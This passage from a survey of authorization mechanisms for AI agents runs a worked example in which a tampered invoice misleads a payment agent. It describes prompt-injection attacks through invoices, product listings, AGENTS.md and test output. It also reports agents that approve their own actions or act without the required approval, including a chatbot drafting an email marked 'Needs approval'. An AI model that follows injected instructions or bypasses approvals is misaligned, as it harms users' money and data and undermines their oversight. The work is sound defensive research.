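The bank writes the description, so the agent cannot describe the payment misleadingly. Rosomakho and colleagues specify that the client and the authorization server must not rely on the agent's account of the operation. The authorization server may narrow the permission but not broaden it.

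In the draft's example, the challenge expires after five minutes and the access token expires after two. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, single use for high-impact operations and for operations that would have a further effect if repeated. It also recommends tying the token to a key for high-impact operations.

A token's protection also depends on which details it includes. The example describes a payment of £5,000 to "Example Ltd" but omits the recipient's account number. A token with only the plumber's name and £120 might not stop a payment to a different account under the same name. The format allows an account number, so a bank could fix this. The draft is an early individual proposal and expires on 27 December 2026 unless someone renews it.

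*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses what happens after a request enters an organization. A bank may pass a transfer through several internal programs, and a compromised program could change the payee. A transaction token is a signed record of the details that must stay the same throughout, such as an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. It usually lasts minutes or less.

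Each internal program passes on the same token, so the token can't expire after its first use. Tulshibagwale and colleagues state that it isn't resistant to replay, although a program can record transaction numbers and reject repeats. The token is valid only within one organization's trusted systems, so it would complement Alice's grant, not replace it. The working group planned to submit the draft for approval in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding information about the agent to the token, which a token service would update whenever one agent hands work to another.

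The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, has narrower rules. The November 2025 version of *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) makes authorization optional and covers connections over HTTP. Under the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client requesting a token must name the server it wants to use, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, describes these tokens as short-lived and limited to one server.

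Under these rules, a token is tied to a receiving service and has a deadline. A token issued for a calendar server therefore won't work at a payment server. But a token for the payment server doesn't have to specify the plumber as the payee or £120 as the amount.

The table compares the mechanisms with the fields of a grant.

| Mechanism | Action | Arguments | Service | Agent's key | Single use | Deadline |
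|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European payment code | Payment | Amount and payee | Payer's bank | No | Yes | Not part of the linking rule |
| Macaroon | If added | If added | The issuer | If added | Needs a server record | If added |
| OAuth scope | Broad category | No | No | No | No | Set in the token |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Set in the token |
| DPoP proof | Request method | No | Web address | Yes | Optional | Yes |
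| Transaction challenge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommended if high-impact | Recommended if high-impact | Yes |
| Transaction token | Yes | Recommended | One organization's systems | No | Optional | Yes |

A bank could build Alice's grant by combining Rich Authorization Requests with DPoP, enforcing single use, and checking the account's state at the time of payment. The cryptography is ordinary, and most of the work would be agreeing on the arguments for each kind of action and changing the services that receive them.

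### Grants for the wrong payment

Some proposals are meant to catch a misled agent when it asks for a grant. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, suggests a signed "intent digest". When the user makes a request, the harness hashes the request together with the operation it calls for. A tool later compares that operation with the one the agent is attempting. If Alice asked for a document summary, the agent couldn't change a customer's email address, because that operation wouldn't match.

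This wouldn't protect Alice's payment. She asked the agent to pay an invoice and it is making a payment, so the operation matches. The digest that Kale describes doesn't include the payee or the amount, and her request may not have specified them anyway.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also checks where a tool call's arguments came from. The system sits between the agent and its tools and issues a signed token for each call that its policy allows. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. Before issuing it, the system checks that the recipient doesn't come solely from untrusted text, such as a transaction record that a stranger wrote.

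The token doesn't contain the recipient or the amount, so the system relies on the program that requested the token to send the same arguments it checked. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that this program is trustworthy and that the agent can't bypass it. A bank that received the token directly from someone else's harness would also need the hash.

If Alice had given the agent the plumber's account number from her phone call, the system would accept it even if the same number appeared on the invoice, but it would reject the attacker's number. The example policy restricts only the recipient, so a payment of £920 to the plumber's real account would pass.

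If the number appeared only on the invoice, the system would reject the genuine number too. Under the paper's default settings, each refusal reduces the agent's trust score by 30%, so one refusal would lower a score of 0.8 to 0.56. The example policy requires 0.8 for payments, and the agent would need 79 normal actions in a row to reach it again.

Whoever writes the policy could avoid this by marking the account number on invoices as trusted. The system would then issue a grant for whatever number appeared on the invoice, even if someone had replaced the genuine number with an attacker's.

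## Who should approve the action, and how can the approval reflect what the user wants?

A bank adds an anti-CSRF token to every transfer form without asking anyone for approval. This is safe because the token doesn't authorize any particular payment. A per-action grant does authorize a particular payment, so if the bank also issued grants without asking, a misled agent could get one for the attacker's £920 payment.

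A person or program must therefore decide whether to issue each grant. Alice could decide on a confirmation screen, or a program could apply a policy derived from her request. A second AI model could check what the agent proposes. Alice could sign a mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy. These approaches differ most in what the decision-maker knows and whether the agent has read the invoice before the decision.

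### What a confirmation screen has to show

If the screen shows only that the agent is requesting permission to make a payment, Alice can't tell the plumber's payment from the attacker's. The screen has to show the payee, account number and amount that the grant will contain.

Sometimes even the exact details aren't enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

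The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers to find out what would help. Each person used one screen and decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
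| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's quoted instructions and a single statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The user had to judge whether this was allowed.

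Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganizing the information may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

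Even with the best screen, people approved about one unsafe request in four and refused about one legitimate request in seven. Real attacks are also much rarer than in this study. If one request in 1,000 were malicious and people behaved as they did here, they would wrongly refuse nearly 190 legitimate requests for every attack they stopped. They would probably become less careful long before they had refused that many.

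For Alice's payment, a screen like the last one could show her request to pay a £120 invoice next to the agent's proposal to pay £920, and she would have a good chance of noticing the difference. But as with SOPGuard's pop-up, naming the plumber's website as the source of the account number wouldn't reveal that an attacker had changed the number. The bank could help by also showing the account holder's name, although the attacker might have an account under a similar name.

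### Who should draw the screen

The agent shouldn't write the description of the action that the user is asked to approve, because a misled agent may repeat the attacker's false claims. For example, it might tell Alice that it is about to pay the plumber £920, including late fees. Hossain and colleagues' design takes the details from a separate monitor that records what the agent's tools actually do.

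The web page shouldn't display the approval screen either. An attacker may control the page, and an agent that can operate it may be able to click the approval button itself, as Hossen's agents did when they approved a third party's access. The screen therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the bank's app on Alice's phone.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a proposed standard for purchases by AI agents, has a similar requirement. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "Trusted Surface" to display the purchase and obtain the user's consent without relying on a language model. The shopping agent still supplies the purchase details, so the Trusted Surface can accurately display a purchase that the agent should never have proposed.

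The bank must also carry out exactly what Alice approved. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the agent's software executes. A grant prevents this because it contains a hash of the approved details.

Some products don't consistently ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the permission was set to "Needs approval". Apparently, a model had inferred the user's permission from the request. A draft is less serious than a sent email, but users had no setting that would make Claude ask every time.

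### Approval fatigue

People may stop reading confirmation screens if they see too many. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which few people paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like ones they already knew.

Agents can produce far more prompts than app installations do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that handled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because a single session can otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. These figures come only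 from cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

People also approve unnecessary actions when they see only a few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve or deny every action.

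That group approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions, even though each prompt described the action in plain language. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the request but would have done little harm. More worryingly, 35% let the agent read private messages and 32% let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants weren't spending their own money, so they may have been less careful than usual. They took about eight seconds per decision on average.

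General warnings do little to help. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, for example, a travel agent inflated a competitor's price to favour another company. The researchers compared three kinds of warning:

- With a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed that something might be wrong.
- With a reminder beside every reply, 20.0% did.
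- With an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious, 25.0% did.

The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the exact rates are uncertain. The third warning also depends on software detecting the suspicious output, and even then, three quarters of the people who received it noticed nothing.

The number of prompts depends partly on the defence. At the rates Zverev and colleagues measured, someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would see about 37 prompts with SPIDES and four with SOPGuard. Michael and Roesner found that users of commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely control.

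### A policy derived from the request

A policy can settle some decisions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. This model receives only the request and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and email addresses. An ordinary program then checks every action against the policy.

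In one example, a user named Alice asks an agent to read her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy lets the agent send email only from her account, only to addresses at work.com, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It doesn't let the agent delete anything. Each rule comes with a short explanation, so Alice or an expert can check it.

The researchers tried Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none under a fixed policy that blocked all changes. The researchers also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails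 requested.

That exception shows the main limit of this approach. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the policy has to permit actions that nobody can predict without reading the email. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca can't predict such actions.

Paying an invoice is a milder case of the same problem. If Alice asks her agent to pay the plumber's £120 invoice, the policy can allow one payment of exactly £120. This would stop the agent from paying £920, whatever the invoice contained. But the policy can't include the plumber's account number, because Alice didn't give it. If it allows any account, the attacker can still get £120. If it allows only payees already saved at the bank, the payment is safe, but the agent can't pay a new plumber.

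If Alice simply asks the agent to pay the invoice, the amount is unknown too. The policy could set a limit, such as £200, but an attacker who guessed it could ask for £199.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that no part of a policy should come from a language model. In this view, the people who run the system should write the lists of approved accounts and the spending limits, and these should not change during a conversation. If a model could write its own permissions, an attacker who influenced its actions could influence the permissions too.

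This is a strong objection to letting Alice's agent write a policy after it has read the invoice. It is weaker against Conseca, because the model that writes the policy doesn't read the invoice, though that model might still misunderstand the request. People can also make mistakes when they write rules. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's own program had a flaw in how it compared amounts with the limit, so it accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "NaN" ("not a number").

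Checks on specific values are not yet standard. Mellafe Zuvic examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but none checked by default whether the agent was authorized to use the account or amount it had chosen.

Users could also write the policy themselves, but in Yan's study this didn't work well. A second group of participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day.

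The group with rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. When a rule led to a prompt, participants approved the unrequested action 66.8% of the time. The study doesn't establish why the group with rules blocked fewer, because the two designs differed in several ways and the comparison wasn't fully randomized: Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules.

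### A second model as the checker

Chrome's User Alignment Critic can veto a proposed action that doesn't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, and Parker doesn't specify what that metadata includes. To judge a payment, the critic would need the payee and the amount, which may come from the attacker's page. An account number leaves little room for malicious instructions, but a longer field, such as a payment reference, could contain them.

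When the critic rejects an action, it gives the planning model feedback so that the planner can try again. This helps if the planner made a mistake, but if an attacker has misled the planner, it could use the same feedback to find a version of the action that the critic accepts. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Parker doesn't report how often the critic catches attacks or blocks legitimate actions.

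Yan's study provides some indirect evidence. For a third group of participants, a model reviewed all 18 actions in advance, using the user's task and a neutral description of each action. It referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with three that the task required. The model could not block actions itself, and the participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested ones. Blocking every referred action would have stopped these, but also the three that the task required. The test involved no attacker trying to mislead the model.

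Chrome also asks the user to confirm visits to banks and other sensitive sites, and the user has to approve signing in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. The planning model can't read those passwords. Parker writes that before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or let the user complete the step. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will recognize every payment.

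If Alice asked to pay £120, the critic might catch the £920 payment, but not a false account number. If she asked only to pay the invoice, even £920 might seem consistent with her goal. Chrome should then pause before the payment, and Alice might see the bank's real form already filled in with the attacker's details.

### Mandates signed in advance

AP2 lets a user approve a purchase with a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. In version 0.2, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain items, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them.

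When the user is present, a purchase works as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface displays them, confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs them.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the payment.
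5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current order and collects the money.

Both mandates include a hash of the merchant's signed order, so the agent can't use them for a different order. These are "closed" mandates in AP2's terms, and they are very similar to per-action grants.

The user can also sign "open" mandates and leave the agent to shop alone. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first has to state its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it. An open mandate can limit the amount, the payees and the total budget, among other things. It also contains the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it.

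When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates itself, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the user's limits. A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets those limits can ask the user to return and approve it.

An open mandate is easier to misuse than a single-use grant. A misled agent could try to make several purchases with the same mandate, each within the limits. AP2 forbids the agent from signing a second purchase until it receives proof that the first one failed. But the payment companies may choose whether to reject overlapping purchases, and those that don't rely on the agent's software to obey the rule. With a per-action grant, the bank enforces single use.

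AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol's designers don't expect mandates to prevent bad choices, but if an attacker persuades an agent to choose a poor product, the user's limits cap the possible loss.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested how easily an attacker could influence these choices. They built a shopping system based on an earlier version of AP2, with four agents all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes and was available to approve the purchase.

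In the first attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description. The shopping agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials. Without the attack, it ranked products by how well they matched the request. In six trials, the product clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the instruction's effect was less clear. The mandates remained cryptographically valid throughout.

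In the second attack, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' information from the agent that stored payment details. The attack succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, including one in which the system accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else. This seems to be a flaw in how the system controlled access to data, which mandates aren't meant to fix. Version 0.2 of AP2 requires ordinary code to carry out its checks, even when a company uses an AI agent.

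The study was small and used only one shopping request. It measured which product the agent ranked first, not whether a person would have bought it. A user who wanted a particular brand might notice the wrong one on the Trusted Surface. But the screen shows only the product the agent chose, so the user may not realize the agent passed over a better one.

Suppose the plumber accepts payments through AP2, and the altered invoice directs Alice's agent to the attacker's online shop. The shop can sign its own £920 order, because the merchant's signature doesn't prove that the merchant is the plumber. If the agent prepares mandates for this order, the Trusted Surface shows Alice the shop's name and the amount, and the payment is valid if she signs.

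Alice is safer if she signs an open mandate before the agent reads the invoice. The mandate could limit the payment to £120 and name the plumber as the only payee, so the attacker's order would fail both checks. But she would need to get the plumber's correct merchant details from somewhere other than the invoice. If the mandate set only the £120 limit, the attacker could still take £120.

### Dividing the decision

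Software and people can share the approval decision. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should handle whatever it can decide reliably and refer uncertain cases to a person, with an explanation of what information is missing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions and separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

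For Alice's payment, a policy based on her request could fix the amount at £120 and allow only one transfer. A second model could block actions unrelated to the invoice. Alice would then need to confirm only the account number. The confirmation screen could show that this number appears only on the invoice page, and suggest that she phone the plumber on a number she already has.

If Alice confirms the account, the bank could save it as a payee, and her agent could pay the next invoice without asking about the account number again. This would mean fewer prompts, but the first approval would matter more, because if she approved the attacker's account by mistake, later payments to the plumber could go there too.

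## How well do narrow permissions work when they are tested?

A permission can cover a tool, such as the bank's transfer function, a task, such as paying one invoice, or a single action, such as sending £120 to a stated account once. Researchers have tested several systems that limit what an agent may do, but most of the published tests concern permissions for tools and tasks. Few of the systems issue a permission as narrow as Alice's grant for one payment.

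### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Mellafe Zuvic traced what three agent toolkits do after a model proposes a tool call and found that they don't check accounts or amounts by default. LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the values the model supplied. They may first check the format, for example that an amount is a number. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments, adds a list of allowed actions and an access key with limited powers, but it also passes on the model's choice of customer and amount.

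These checks confirm that the agent may use the transfer tool, but not that the user wants this particular transfer. A bank that accepts any transfer request that carries a valid cookie has the same problem.

Mellafe Zuvic tested LangChain on a simulated merchant account, using a fixed output in place of a misled model. The output contained a call to send the merchant's payouts to an attacker, and LangChain made the change. Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on the operator's list of approved accounts.

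ScopeGate also refused 48 prepared attacks, which included altered spellings and invalid amounts. A model then made 29 unauthorized attempts, and none succeeded, even though it received the reason for each refusal so that it could adapt. All 10 legitimate calls in the main control test went through. These results mostly confirm that the program compares values correctly. The payment tests used a list with one approved account, so they don't show how well the method would suit a business that often pays new suppliers.

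*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) used broader permissions, the OAuth scopes that services already define. The researchers collected the scopes of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and recorded which operations each scope allows. When an agent submits a plan, a solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it, and the user approves any new ones. A separate program then checks every call.

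Language models were less reliable than the solver at finding the smallest set of permissions. Proprietary models found it in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–7% to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was 18–60%, depending on the type of user.

There may be more than one "smallest" set of scopes, because two sets can each be sufficient without either containing the other. MiniScope chooses between them by assigning each scope a weight. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is the only one.

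The evaluation of MiniScope covered permissions, running time and user effort, but not whether attacks succeeded. MiniScope also doesn't restrict what an agent does within a granted scope. If Alice lets an agent send email, MiniScope doesn't prevent a misled agent from emailing someone she didn't intend.

### AgentCap and Progent

AgentCap comes closer to a per-action grant. A policy engine issues a signed token for each call that the developer's policy permits, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each agent with and without AgentCap on the 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks in AgentDojo, and on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark.

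| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without AgentCap | Successful attacks, with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

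When there was no attack, the GPT-5.4 agent completed seven fewer AgentDojo tasks with AgentCap than without it, and the GPT-4o agent completed three fewer. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few tasks could be due to chance. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others succeeded because the policy left an argument unrestricted or didn't label a source as untrusted.

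The policies probably suited the benchmark better than they would suit real users, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote them after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks, and a developer can't read users' requests in advance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did fix the policies before the test and included no rules against particular attack texts. They leave tests against attackers who adapt to AgentCap for future work.

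In a smaller experiment, an expiry time and a call limit did little without a check on what each call would do. With only those two limits, the system let through eight calls before the call limit ran out. The full version of AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for each task. For example, a rule might let an agent send Slack messages only to the user alice. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules, and a solver checks whether each change would allow any new calls. Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the rules, but changes that widen them need approval.

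Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. In these tests, the software approved every widening of the agents' permissions. Human review reduced the AgentDojo rate to 0%, and only 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao obtained a less favourable result for Progent. In their AgentDojo test with GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.0% of harmless tasks with Progent and 78.4% with AgentCap, while attack success was about the same. They explain that Progent's rules often rejected legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated. But the test compared rules that a model wrote for Progent during each task with rules that people wrote for AgentCap beforehand, with the benchmark's tasks in front of them.

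Progent's automatic narrowing could also fail in Alice's case. Suppose the first rule allows a payment of £120 to any account, because Alice didn't give the account number. After reading the altered invoice, the model might propose allowing payments only to the attacker's account. That change would narrow the rule, so Progent would apply it without asking her.

### Separate permissions for each agent in CapScope

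Some tasks involve several agents, each of which needs only some of the permissions. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested this idea with CapScope, a system for agents that write software. An orchestrator divides up a repair, a second agent runs the tests, a third edits the code, and a fourth runs the tests again.

Before any agent reads the project's files, a language model receives the user's request and the file names. It proposes which files and commands the repair will need. The harness sets these as the limit for the whole task, then gives each agent a subset.

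In one example, a test's output includes a false notice that a signing key has changed and instructions to write a new key into a source file. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins. If all the agents share one policy, the agent that runs the tests can make this change, because the policy has to let some agent edit source files. Under CapScope, the agent that runs the tests can't edit anything.

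The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. Bouras and colleagues put malicious instructions in five places: the README, AGENTS.md (a file of instructions for agents), a skill file (a reusable prompt), a comment in the code, and the output of the tests. The instructions were to take an ordinary-looking action that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four conditions, for 300 runs in total, using the model qwen3.5-flash.

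| Condition | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents have full access | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy made almost no difference because it blocked familiar dangers, such as destructive commands and access to sensitive files, and the attacks used neither. Writing a policy for the task helped, but giving each agent its own permissions helped far more.

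Even with CapScope, the model was misled into proposing the malicious action in 34 of the 75 runs. All three successful attacks came from AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that malicious text can influence the permissions one agent requests for another, or an agent may receive broader permissions than it needs.

Runs with CapScope took about twice as long as runs with full access. Agents often repeated an action after it was refused, and five runs reached the 15-minute time limit. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial permissions didn't allow the agent to edit the file with the bug. The projects were very small, so the results may not apply to longer work.

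This kind of separation works well when the agent that reads the malicious text doesn't need the power the attacker wants. It wouldn't protect Alice's payment, because the agent that pays would still need the account number from the agent that reads the invoice.

### ceLLMate and browser requests

Because a browser agent's clicks have no fixed effect, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, checked the HTTP requests that the clicks produce. Their system works as follows:

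1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists its requests and what each one does, such as placing an order.
2. The site, or another trusted party, writes a set of policies, such as allowing purchases up to a maximum amount.
3. A language model reads the user's task, chooses the narrowest suitable policies and fills in details such as the amount.
4. The user confirms the policies, and a browser extension checks the agent's requests against them.

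Three models chose the right policies for 94–100% of tasks in each category, including shopping, travel and software projects. They did less well when they also had to fill in details. They got both the policies and the details right in 26 to 31 of the 32 shopping tasks. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart.

Meng and colleagues tested the extension's security using two tasks on GitLab, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. The prompt injections in an existing benchmark rarely succeeded, so the researchers wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks directly, such as deleting a project or registering an attacker's access key. The extension blocked all 12.

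This shows that the extension can enforce its rules even if an attacker controls the agent completely. But none of the attacks used an action that the policies allowed. A malicious comment would have gone through, because ceLLMate doesn't check what a permitted comment contains. The researchers also didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete with the extension running. In a browsing test that normally took 13.9 seconds, the extension increased the time by 7.25% to 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap.

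A $50 limit on each purchase wouldn't stop an agent from buying two carts at $49 each. ceLLMate has an optional counter that can allow a purchase "only once", but Meng and colleagues report no test of it.

### Permission for one action in PAuth

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, in which each service uses the user's request to work out exactly what action to expect. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account. The user signs the request so that the agent can't change it. A language model at Chase translates the request into a rule that the payee must be Citi and the amount must be the balance divided by four. The model doesn't read web pages or other outside data, so they can't influence the rule.

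Citi signs the balance it reports. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a $300 payment to Citi, but it asks the user before accepting a payment of $301 or a payment to anyone else.

The PAuth evaluation covered 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that departed from them by changing an amount or recipient, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition such as a budget limit. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It accepted all 100 tasks after unclear requests had been rewritten to include every detail. With the original wording, it accepted only 71, and the user had to approve something in the other 29. Translating a task cost $0.002 to $0.038 on average, and every service involved had to do it separately.

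Alice's request to pay an invoice resembles the 29 unclear tasks, because the bank can't determine the account number from it. PAuth would prompt her, and she might approve the attacker's number. If the plumber's website supplied a signed account number, the bank could accept it without prompting her, and false text on the invoice would no longer affect the payment. But an attacker who changed the account number in the website's records would still succeed, because PAuth relies on each site to report its own data correctly.

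### Tests of single use

Neither AgentCap nor PAuth reports a separate test of repeated actions, so their results don't show how much single-use permissions help. PAuth relies on the service to stop an agent from reusing an authorized call in another session. ScopeGate requires an identifier that can help a service recognize repeats, but its published procedure checks only that the identifier is present.

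Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested single use directly. They gave agents 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, then made the outcome uncertain, for example by dropping the service's reply. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the reply was lost and 24% when the agent restarted or another agent took over.

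Single-use tokens alone didn't prevent duplicate actions. The system always rejected used tokens, but it issued a new one each time an agent asked to repeat the action.

The CapLease system keeps a lasting record of each confirmation and the action it covers. If an agent asks again under the same confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record instead of authorizing another payment. It prevented all duplicates in the tests, provided that the receiving service also recognized repeated requests by a fixed identifier. An ordinary server-side record with the same information worked equally well, so the protection came from the record, not the token's format.

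Xu and colleagues also compared other systems on 282 workflows. Progent, which isn't designed to track how often an agent uses a permission, allowed every repeat. They tested *SUDP* (2026) too, in which a separate program holds a secret, such as a password or key, and uses it only for the operation the user authorized. SUDP rejected reused grants, but it issued a new grant under the same confirmation every time.

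The system also has to recognize when two requests mean the same thing. Tool-specific rules for comparing requests reduced the share of missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9%. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes replay tests on a system that relies on expiry times and patterns in an agent's requests rather than nonces. Those tests cover the detection of repeats, not single-use permissions.

### Simulated accounts

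None of these studies reports a test of per-action grants on live websites with people's real accounts. AgentDojo's bank is simulated, and PAuth also used invented data, even when its services ran separately. MiniScope took its permissions from real applications, but a language model wrote the requests. In ceLLMate's largest test, models chose policies for sites such as Amazon without carrying out the tasks. SPIDES ran on 28 imitation websites.

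The percentages are also hard to compare across studies, because the blocked calls in ceLLMate came from a script, whereas an attack on AgentCap first had to mislead a model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

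### What websites would have to supply

AgentCap, Progent, ScopeGate and CapScope need no changes to websites, because they check each call before it leaves the agent's software. The developer or operator has to supply the rules or check rules that a model writes. These systems offer no protection if the agent can also reach the bank through Alice's logged-in browser.

ceLLMate asks more of websites. Meng and colleagues built a sitemap of 51 GitLab operations by hand and compare the work to writing technical documentation. The site would have to update the sitemap when it added an operation or changed an address. If a policy depended on a price displayed on the page, a new page layout could break it too, unless developers gave the price a permanent label.

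PAuth requires each participating service to run a language model, sign its data and check incoming calls. Sharma and colleagues provide software that adds these functions to an MCP server without changing its existing tools. An organization could run a proxy for a website that doesn't take part, but security would then depend on the proxy. Each service has to read the user's request, so Alice's bank might learn about parts of a task that have nothing to do with her account.

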